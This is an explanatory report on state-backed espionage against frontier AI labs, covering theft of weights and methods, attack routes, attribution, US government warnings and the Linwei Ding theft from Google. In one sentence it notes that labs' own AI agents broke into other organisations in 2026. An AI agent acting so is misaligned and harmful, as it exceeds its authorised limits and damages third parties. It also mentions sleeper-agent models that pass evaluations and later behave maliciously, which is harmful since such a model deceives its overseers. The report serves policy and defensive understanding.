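# State-backed attacks on frontier AI labs: government warnings, known cases and the trend

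## What state-backed attackers want from an AI lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. In a state-backed attack, people employed, paid or directed by a government try to steal from a lab, spy on it, damage its work or misuse its systems. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). By November the labs were recruiting from the US intelligence services to defend themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence company, who believes that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" that they target countries.

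A foreign ministry and an AI lab both have secrets worth reading, but the lab also has things a thief can use. How useful they are depends a good deal on what the thief already owns.

### What a lab holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for a 2024 study of how to protect weights. The study concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, data and the lab's own methods. It cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word). These figures are from 2024, but the large gap between the two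 costs makes weights worth stealing. A thief also escapes the lab's supervision, because the lab can't log or refuse the thief's requests or close the account.

A thief needs more than a model's weights to run it as a service. One requirement is the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, although RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. Getting enough chips is a bigger obstacle, at least for China. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy journal, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

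The shortage would make it hard to offer a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, but it would probably not stop an intelligence service from running one for a few hundred hackers. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a partial workaround, which is to use the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs less computing power to run.

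The thief also needs staff who can improve the model, because a stolen copy doesn't get the lab's later improvements. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If that gap holds, Chinese developers would match a newly released American model on their own in well under a year, and a stolen copy that nobody had improved would be worth little by then.

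Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model better, stay useful for longer than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen weights let someone use one model, while a stolen method can improve every model they later build. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, so a country short of chips has a particular reason to want them. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have obtained a model, but could have made any language model much more usable.

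These secrets can also be very small. Weights fill terabytes, but experts at the study's workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. However, a method is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they could still sell it to someone who has them. Some methods also give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them independently.

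The third kind of asset is unreleased results, meaning models still in testing and findings the lab has not published. The Cipher Brief piece ranks internal models above public ones as a target because they are the most advanced and some of them help to develop their successors. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that AI companies' unpublished discoveries seriously threaten encryption, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek article that relays the Financial Times. A foreign service that obtained such a discovery early might use it on encrypted messages it had already collected. US officials added that the danger is neither immediate nor general. A thief would presumably still need specialists to turn the mathematics into a working attack, and would have to finish before the targets changed their encryption.

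A spy who steals an AI lab's customer data learns a lot about the customers but almost nothing about how to build a model. People and companies give AI systems source code, contracts and drafts of all kinds, and the spy has to find the valuable items among many trivial ones. The stakes are higher with government work. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that as US nuclear weapons laboratories and AI companies share more data, attackers could take sensitive material from the companies without breaching the laboratories.

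Finally, attackers want access to restricted models. Labs reserve some models for vetted customers and close their services to some countries. A state that gets in anyway can use the model immediately, without chips of its own. But because it doesn't have a copy of the model, the lab can monitor its use and cut it off. The state can still keep the model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The labs' terms forbid doing this to build a rival model.

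### Theft, surveillance, sabotage and unauthorised use

Theft and surveillance are two of the four aims an attacker may have. Theft means copying something, usually weights or methods. Because a method can fit into a sentence or two, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat hidden microphones and glimpses of a screen as high-priority threats. For an attacker after weights, these techniques would be one small step in a much longer operation. Surveillance means watching the lab over time. A government may want to know how far a rival has got, or who its customers are, without planning to build the model itself.

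Sabotage means damaging the lab's work or secretly altering it. The Cipher Brief piece cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which looked harmless in evaluations but behaved maliciously later. A state that could interfere with training might plant such behaviour in a model meant for the armed forces or the power grid. The experiments show that the technique can work, but not that any state has tried it on a lab. The remaining aim is unauthorised use, which means running the lab's models against its rules, for instance to help write malware.

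The victim often cannot tell which of these the attacker intended, since an intruder who can read files may also be able to change them. Governments more or less tolerate spying. The European think tank interface cites the view that espionage for national security is an "implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted state practice". But CSIS worries that if a thief who wants only commercial secrets turns up in systems close to a nuclear weapons laboratory, officials could mistake the theft for reconnaissance and respond far more harshly than it deserved.

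### The routes in

Attackers can reach a lab in five ways:

- Remote intrusion: they break in over the internet, through a flaw in software, a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee.
- Insiders: an employee or contractor with legitimate access hands over secrets, whether for money, under threat or because a foreign service placed them in the job.
- Suppliers: they tamper with software, hardware or a service that the lab uses, or rob a supplier that holds the lab's information.
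- Physical access: someone enters a building, plants a device, steals a laptop or picks up signals that equipment gives off.
- Ordinary customer accounts: they sign up like anyone else, or go through resellers that hide who and where they are.

The last of these doesn't require a break-in. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a grey market of resellers, nicknamed "transfer stations", that companies in China use to get around the labs' geographic restrictions.

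RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing weights, from attacks on outdated software to armed break-ins, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 for stealing a lab's methods. States have the money and staff to use the rare and difficult ones. RAND compares a standard operation by a leading cyber power to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and says the top powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year. For a top priority, it envisions an operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

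State-backed attackers may not need sophisticated methods. The experts in the 2026 study thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and staff who fall for a trick. This makes it harder to work out who was behind an attack, because states and other attackers will both use simple methods if they work.

### Four grades of link to a state

"China did it" can mean that an intelligence officer broke in, or that a Chinese company did and the government looked away. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, an Atlantic Council paper, proposed a spectrum of state responsibility to sort out such cases. Its ends, as TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012) notes, are "state-prohibited" and "state-integrated". The full scale has ten levels, which is more than the public evidence on AI labs can usually support. Four grades will do:

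- Run by the state: members of an intelligence service, the armed forces or another government body carry out the attack themselves.
- Paid or directed by the state: a contractor, criminal group, company or recruited insider acts for a government's money or on its instructions.
- Tolerated with the state's knowledge: the government knows of the activity and lets it go on, but nobody has shown that it paid for it or gave orders.
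- Merely to the state's benefit: the government stands to gain, and nobody has shown that it even knew.

"State-backed" properly covers attacks that a government runs, pays for or directs. Some writers, such as interface, also count attacks that a state only encourages, which this report would call "tolerated". The narrower definition is closer to the legal one. Canada's stated position, collected by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, is that a state is responsible for what outsiders do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

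The distillation dispute shows why it matters whether a state ordered a campaign, tolerated it or only benefited from it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and judged that this likely happened with the Chinese government's awareness, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Awareness amounts to toleration, which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered the campaigns, and the agencies called even awareness only likely. The claim that Beijing benefited is weaker still, since almost anything that leaks from an American lab to a Chinese company could help Beijing in some way.

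This scale excludes several incidents in 2026 in which the labs' own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations. These were serious security failures, but no government was behind them, so they don't count as state attacks.

### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and for whom. Investigators of a remote intrusion start with traces such as network addresses, malicious code and the intruder's active hours. They rarely catch anyone in the act, so they reconstruct the intruder's methods and compare them with those of known groups, as ORF America, a think tank, explains. If the methods match, investigators can use what they already believe about the group and its ties to a government, but any mistakes in those beliefs carry over to the new attribution.

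Traces can mislead, and attackers can fake them. Another article in The Cipher Brief imagines an intrusion during Moscow business hours, from a Russian address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. The intruder could be a Russian intelligence officer, a Russian criminal with no government ties, or a foreigner posing as a Russian. To link an intrusion to a government, analysts also draw on intercepted communications, human sources, history and politics. Lin, who writes on cyber policy for the Hoover Institution, argues that every kind of attribution involves some uncertainty, and that identifying the party ultimately responsible is largely a legal and political question as well as a factual one.

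For this reason careful analysts state how confident they are. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* uses a version of the US intelligence scale in which "high confidence" requires sound argument, consistent reporting from several sources and few gaps in the intelligence, but still doesn't mean certainty. The Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied governments' official accusations and found that only some mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence. Much of the best evidence is secret, and an agency that publishes it may lose the source.

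Healey thought analysts had become fixated on identifying the attacking machines. He argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and that they could hold a country responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or its citizens. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a response, but it is less helpful for establishing what happened, because it doesn't distinguish between a government that ran an attack and one that failed to stop it.

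In insider cases, investigators usually know who the suspect is, and a court can test whether he copied the files. It is often much harder to show that a foreign government asked him to.

All of this applies only to attacks that someone has detected and disclosed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable intruders typically stay hidden for years, so a lab with no known breach may still have been breached.

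## How governments brief AI labs, and what the briefings say

An intelligence agency may learn of a break-in at a lab before the lab does, because it can watch the attackers as well as the victim. Agencies pass on warnings in several ways, from closed meetings with a few executives to notices that anyone can read. More detailed warnings generally reach fewer people. The public mostly gets the vaguest ones, and learns about the others when someone who attended a briefing talks to a reporter.

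### Classified sessions for executives

The best-known account of the closed meetings predates most of today's frontier labs. The Information, a technology news site, described how executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Intel met in a secured room at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Officials from the NSA and other agencies gave them top-secret intelligence about threats to the companies' systems from foreign governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran. Both sides described how hackers had compromised them, and the executives answered questions about how they would help the government in a major cyber war.

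The reporter, Efrati (2014), relied on six people who had attended and on others whom the attendees had told. All asked for anonymity because the discussions were supposed to be confidential. He wrote that the visits "continue today" on 3 February 2014, before OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded. The labs may well get similar sessions now, but Efrati's account is not evidence that they do.

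These meetings were part of the Enduring Security Framework, a programme that brought chief executives to Washington two or three times a year, according to Michigan Public's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012). In June 2012 the NSA's director, Alexander, told Google's chairman, Schmidt, by email that 18 American chief executives had helped to launch the programme and that the issues were "generally classified" (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). Some sessions took place nearer the companies. ITPro's *Leaked emails show NSA's close ties with Google* reports that Alexander invited Schmidt to a four-hour meeting on classified threats at a secure site near San Jose. Schmidt replied that he would probably be on the other side of the country.

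Officials gave executives without a security clearance a top-secret one for a day. They then explained what an attacker could do to each executive's company, sometimes by discussing cyberweapons that the United States had built for its own use. They hoped the executives would order repairs.

This kind of briefing has worked at least once. At a session in spring 2010, officials told the executives that they could turn a computer "into a brick". The officials had found that an attacker might be able to rewrite a computer's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and leave the machine useless. The manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but hadn't realised that anyone could exploit it this way. They changed the design, and no damage was done.

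Michigan Public also quotes Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of the security company Mandiant, on a chief executive who found his briefing "life-changing". Bejtlich thought the executive should already have known about the threats. If he was right, classified briefings are useful partly because they get a busy executive's full attention, whether or not the information is very secret.

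A weakness of the format is that a chief executive can order a repair but may not be free to tell the engineers making it why it is needed. That matters less for a known computer flaw than for a warning that, for example, a foreign service is recruiting someone on a particular research team.

### Warnings to one company and warnings to everyone

The FBI can warn companies individually. Agents who learn that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a company, or is trying to, can contact its security staff and share details that help them find the intruder, such as network addresses or malicious files. They can also give "defensive briefings", telling likely targets what a foreign service wants and how it might try to get it. Only a few people at the company need to know about a warning. The public usually finds out only if the company discloses it or prosecutors bring charges, so outsiders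 can't count how many warnings the labs have received.

Public advisories describe the methods agencies have seen, recommend defences and sometimes name a culprit. Because attackers can read them too, agencies leave out anything that would reveal how they detected an attack. Most advisories are also too broad to tell an AI lab much about its own situation. On 22 June 2026, for example, the NSA posted a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies' leaders warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and called for swift action, but their warning was about AI's effect on everyone's security, not about spies stealing from AI companies. The September 2026 advisory on distillation was unusual in treating American models as the target.

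Britain divides this work among three bodies. MI5 is the domestic security service, the National Cyber Security Centre defends against hacking, and the National Protective Security Authority advises organisations on protecting their premises and staff. It is unclear whether any of them holds classified sessions for AI labs, as happens in the United States, but the Five Eyes statement shows that the allies coordinate some public warnings.

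### What comes out through Congress and interviews

Agencies also brief members of Congress and their staff in closed session. A committee can then publish a conclusion without the intelligence behind it. For example, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) discusses foreign targeting of AI companies in general terms in its public part. It also has a classified annex, which only the President, members of the relevant congressional committees and, under special rules, other senators may read.

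Interviews and conference panels are the least formal channel. An official can choose the audience, give a general warning and decline to discuss cases, even when reporters ask for details. Much of the public record on AI espionage consists of such remarks, so their wording deserves close attention.

### The public record from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced that the agency was setting up an AI Security Center. According to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The NSA was already worried about model theft less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

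The center belongs to the part of the NSA that works with private companies. Nakasone said it would draw on foreign intelligence and help develop security guidelines. He also said it would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property", The Record reported. That is a promise to brief companies, but he didn't say how many would hear classified details or how often.

Nakasone and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, gave a blunter warning at an online event for chief executives in January 2024, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC10 Philadelphia. Wray said that 18 of the 20 most successful AI companies were American, and that the executives could be sure foreign adversaries, especially the Chinese, were "actively targeting" their innovation and intellectual property.

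As FBI director, Wray would have known about investigations he couldn't discuss, so his warning deserves some weight. But he named no victim and gave no number of attempts. People also say "bet your bottom dollar" when they are inferring something. Wray could have reached the same conclusion from the value of American AI and China's record in other industries, even if he knew of no attack on a lab.

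At the same event Nakasone said that adversaries were using AI capabilities developed by American companies, which he took as a sign that the United States was ahead. He gave this as a reason to protect the companies' intellectual property, not as an example of theft.

President Biden made the threat part of official policy on 24 October 2024, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage as techniques that competitors have historically used to collect American scientific insights. The list covers science in general, so it suggests what AI labs should expect but doesn't show that these techniques have been used against them.

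The memorandum also gave White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, 90 days to review how well the government's intelligence priorities covered threats to American AI. The Office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other proprietary insights. He promised the AI companies only "appropriate Government assistance", "as necessary". A classified annex covered other issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

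How much of this still applies is uncertain. The memorandum carried out an instruction in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Revoking the order didn't automatically cancel the memorandum, but Trump signed his own national security memorandum on AI in June 2026.

### The "AI security playbook"

In June 2025 four House members, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). The bill would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on how labs should defend themselves against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. It defines theft broadly, to include taking model weights, architectures or "core algorithmic insights" through hacking, insiders or public interfaces.

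To write the playbook, the NSA would have to interview experts, hold roundtables, visit the facilities where companies develop AI and review the companies' security documents. It would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND. The playbook's general guidelines would be public, while its detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex.

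The bill's most ambitious part would require the NSA to identify any level of security that labs couldn't reach without substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. The sponsors said this would not authorise any regulation. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill in November 2025, as FedScoop reported.

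Congress enacted something narrower the following month. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the provision, and the contents list of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) confirms that it became law. The NSA must develop guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". It must identify vulnerabilities (including to sabotage), the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary, and ways to detect and recover from attacks.

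The law doesn't use the word "playbook" or call for the hypothetical government project. The House bill would require the NSA to consult prominent developers and deliver a final report within 270 days, whereas section 6601 says it *may* work with companies that volunteer and sets no deadline. The NSA must "publish" the guidance, but it may do so at a classified level and share it only with the organisations its director thinks appropriate, so it could comply without releasing anything to the public.

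### The 2026 order and Clayton's warning

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Its main instruction to the NSA, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), is to develop a classified process for measuring how capable commercial AI models are at hacking. The order also invites developers of the most powerful models to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, under a "voluntary framework" (R&D World, 2026). The national security memorandum from the same week opens by calling AI one of the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security.

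The NSA's assessment is mandatory, even though early access is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that officials may tell developers the results or not, "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA uses a classified benchmark that a company "can't see or contest" to decide which models count as "covered". His complaint is about due process, but the arrangement also affects espionage. A lab would presumably want to know if the NSA considered its next model a dangerous hacking tool, since that would make the model more attractive to foreign intelligence services.

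In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking extensively with leading developers. "We want access to all the models," he told a conference audience, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't name the companies taking part. Kosiba was describing the government's access to the companies' models, but the talks also give the NSA and the labs regular contact, which could make it easier to pass on warnings about spies.

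Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, made the most prominent recent statement in a CNBC interview on 16 October 2026. He also chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI policy that had first met the day before. Clayton said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage "are realities", Asianet Newsable reported. He said companies and the government both "need to be wary", according to Frudd in The Epoch Times.

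Clayton pointed to the recording device found at OpenAI that month as a sign of how far people would go, but did not call it state-sponsored. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability in AI that the United States had to stay ahead of, without accusing any of them of a particular theft from a lab.

### When the labs brief the government

News reports about "classified briefings" and AI companies can also refer to briefings that the companies give about their own models. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held briefings about new models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes an event in Washington where OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government. OpenAI was also starting to brief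 members of the Five Eyes so that they could apply for access.

The same month, both companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. A committee aide told Axios that the sessions covered what such models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models.

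But in these briefings the companies were informing the officials. The briefings are evidence that the government wanted to understand the models, and OpenAI gave them partly to sign up government users. We can't learn from them whether spies had attacked either company. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, did tell the Washington audience that the company hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence, which suggests that it thought the existing ones could be better.

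### How to read "likely"

American intelligence analysts have an official vocabulary for probability. Congress demanded better standards after the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the current rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. Analysts who express a probability must choose from these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
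|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In September 2026, the agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns. If they were following the scale, "likely" means they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government was unaware.

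Public statements may not follow the ICD 203 framework. A former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments argues in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it, because analysts find it restrictive and cumbersome. It is safer to read "likely" in a public statement as "more probable than not" and to treat the framework's exact percentages with caution.

The directive separates probability from confidence, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst with one unproven source might think a government probably ordered an attack but have low confidence in that view. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

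These rules cover intelligence analysis, not what politicians or agency heads say in interviews, so Wray's "actively targeting" and Clayton's "realities" don't correspond to any probability on the scale. The rules also exclude purely law enforcement information, such as the evidence in a criminal case, which a court tests by different standards. Biden's "almost certainly" seems borrowed from the analysts' vocabulary, where it would mean a probability of at least 95 percent. He applied it to what foreign states *aim* to do, and one can be almost certain that a rival government wants a lab's secrets without knowing whether it has ever tried to take them.

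### What secrecy and self-interest do to the warnings

Besides giving a probability, intelligence analysts working under ICD 203 should describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say whether their judgement has changed since the last assessment. Public warnings leave out most of this detail, usually to protect the sources.

As a result, a reader can't tell whether "the Chinese are targeting AI companies" is based on one intercepted message or fifty intrusions. Two officials who issue warnings a year apart may be referring to the same incident. The lack of comparison with earlier assessments is a particular problem, because successively stronger warnings could mean that attacks have increased or only that officials have become more willing to talk about them.

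The officials giving the warnings also have interests. Nakasone was announcing a new center, and Wray was asking executives to work with the FBI. Clayton treated espionage as a reason for the United States to stay at the cutting edge of AI. Espionage is at least as good a reason to improve security, since a lab that moves faster without better protection gives thieves more to steal. These interests don't mean that the officials were exaggerating. They also have reasons to withhold information, and may know about worse cases than they have hinted at.

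AI labs can cite foreign theft when they want government help or action against Chinese competitors, but disclosing their own breaches could alarm customers and investors. The pressure to stay quiet is probably growing. SecureWorld noted that Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock market listing on the day Trump signed his June order, and that OpenAI was reportedly considering a listing too. A company's silence about an attack is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

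The federal crime of economic espionage currently requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one. The intelligence bill now before the Senate would count any business based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as such a body. If it becomes law, prosecutors could charge someone with economic espionage for helping an ordinary private company in China, so the charge would be much weaker evidence that a state was involved.

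### The complaint that labs still hear too little

The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August 2026 that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms on counterintelligence, meaning defence against foreign spies. It didn't say who it had heard this from. The committee wanted faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let someone see particular secrets without holding a regular clearance.

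The committee directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a strategy for giving AI developers threat intelligence and defensive briefings. Computing infrastructure providers and academic and nonprofit researchers would also be eligible. In return, the agencies would ask for voluntary reports of compromised networks, tampering with training data or software, sabotage, and attempts to extract a model's capabilities. The committee encouraged the agencies to use existing arrangements that keep such reports confidential and legally protect companies that share information. Otherwise, a lab might reasonably fear that reporting a breach would lead to publicity or a lawsuit.

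The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would create a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA's AI Security Center shares intelligence with frontier developers. Senators with access to classified briefings would be unlikely to propose this if the labs were already getting everything they needed from the center, which Nakasone announced in 2023.

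Kosiba's remarks that August are the closest the agencies have come to a reply. Extensive talks with developers suggest that the NSA isn't ignoring them. But Kosiba was describing the NSA's wish to examine models, while the committee was complaining about what the labs hear in return, so both could be right.

As early as 2012, Mike McConnell, a former Director of National Intelligence, asked how the government could share threat information with American companies "at the unclassified level in real time". Faster clearances would help some executives and security staff at the labs, but they would help research teams less because clearances generally go only to US citizens. Biden acknowledged in his memorandum that American AI depends in substantial part on people who moved to the US from abroad. Many of the researchers whom a foreign service might approach could therefore still be excluded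 when officials explain the threat.

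## The theft of Google's AI data-centre secrets by Linwei Ding

Outsiders can't check most official warnings about AI espionage, but one theft from a leading AI company has been tried in a criminal court. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

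Ding took no model weights, and he worked on Google's data centres rather than at Google DeepMind. But Google trains its Gemini models on the kind of equipment his files described.

### How Ding copied the files

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23, took a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use, to run machine learning efficiently. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says this job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and about the AI models that ran on them.

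Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020, according to a detailed account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In April 2022, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu asked to speak to him. They had a video call in May, and on 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account.

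Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software that monitored its network for confidential documents being sent out, but a member of its security team testified that Ding's copying had removed details the software relied on, such as who wrote a document and which folder it came from.

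Prosecutors said the method helped him evade detection. It may also have been a habit, since he had kept notes in the same app from his first day at Google, including a summary of a self-help book. He continued the uploads until 2 May 2023.

The reported size of the theft grew as the case went on. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 confidential files, and the 2025 indictment raised this to more than 1,000, as Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* notes. By the trial, they counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* gives a figure of "more than two thousand pages", which appears to cover only the pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. The Wire China puts these at 2,425. Prosecutors divided them into 105 separate secrets.

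### What the files covered

The indictment groups the secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of technology:

- Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU): the design of its components, the machines that hold the chips, and the software that runs them.
- Google's GPU systems: the machines and software that Google built around GPUs bought from another company.
- The SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines: the design of its custom chip, and its software.

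Leading models are too big to train on one chip, so engineers divide the work among thousands. These chips have to exchange results constantly, and if the network is slow or the software schedules the work badly, expensive chips sit idle. The Wire China says that joining chips together can shorten training from years to possibly weeks. A rival that learned how Google does this might therefore train better models with the chips it already had, without needing Google's weights.

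Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia.

It is less clear how much a small start-up could have done with the files. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. A defence witness could be expected to say this, but one of the companies that interviewed Ding had raised a related doubt before anyone accused him of theft. It told the recruiter that Google's infrastructure was mostly self-developed and highly integrated, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

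The TPU designs would probably have been the hardest to use, because a start-up would first have needed someone to manufacture the chips. The files on GPU systems were more practical, since Rongshu planned to buy Nvidia GPUs.

### The two Chinese companies

In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and shares. That August its chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal website, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that once someone had left the job, the requirements covered the documents but not "knowledge". At the time he still worked at Google and had already copied hundreds of documents.

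Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and the chairman planned a supercomputer for training language models and looked for investors. Several leading venture capital firms turned them down, and Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023.

By the end of May he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and set up an email account in the man's name to answer questions. MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November he presented his company to investors in Beijing. A few days later he circulated a document that said of Google's platform for linking ten thousand chips, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." He did not tell Google about either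 company.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files, some with information about employees, so the security team suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. In a video call on 8 December, he told an investigator that he had saved the files as a record of his work and wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

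Around 29 December someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

Google's investigators also watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed an intern scanning his badge on three days in December when he was in China. She testified that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office.

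Google already had many of the controls that security advisers recommend. According to the indictment, it limited the secrets to employees whose work involved them, monitored uploads and restricted network access from China. Limiting access didn't stop Ding, because his own work involved the material. Google's systems were also supposed to raise an alarm if someone's badge and computer were in different places, but Google failed to flag the mismatch when Ding used the badge trick.

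Google missed the theft partly because it logged so much data. Its main monitoring system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events. Evidence of the theft had been in the logs for a year and a half, but nobody had a reason to look up Ding. By 8 December Google had a reason, and if the investigator had searched Ding's full upload history then, as Google did three weeks later, he would probably have found the theft before Ding downloaded the files. Google could also have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, which would have stopped this method whatever the files looked like.

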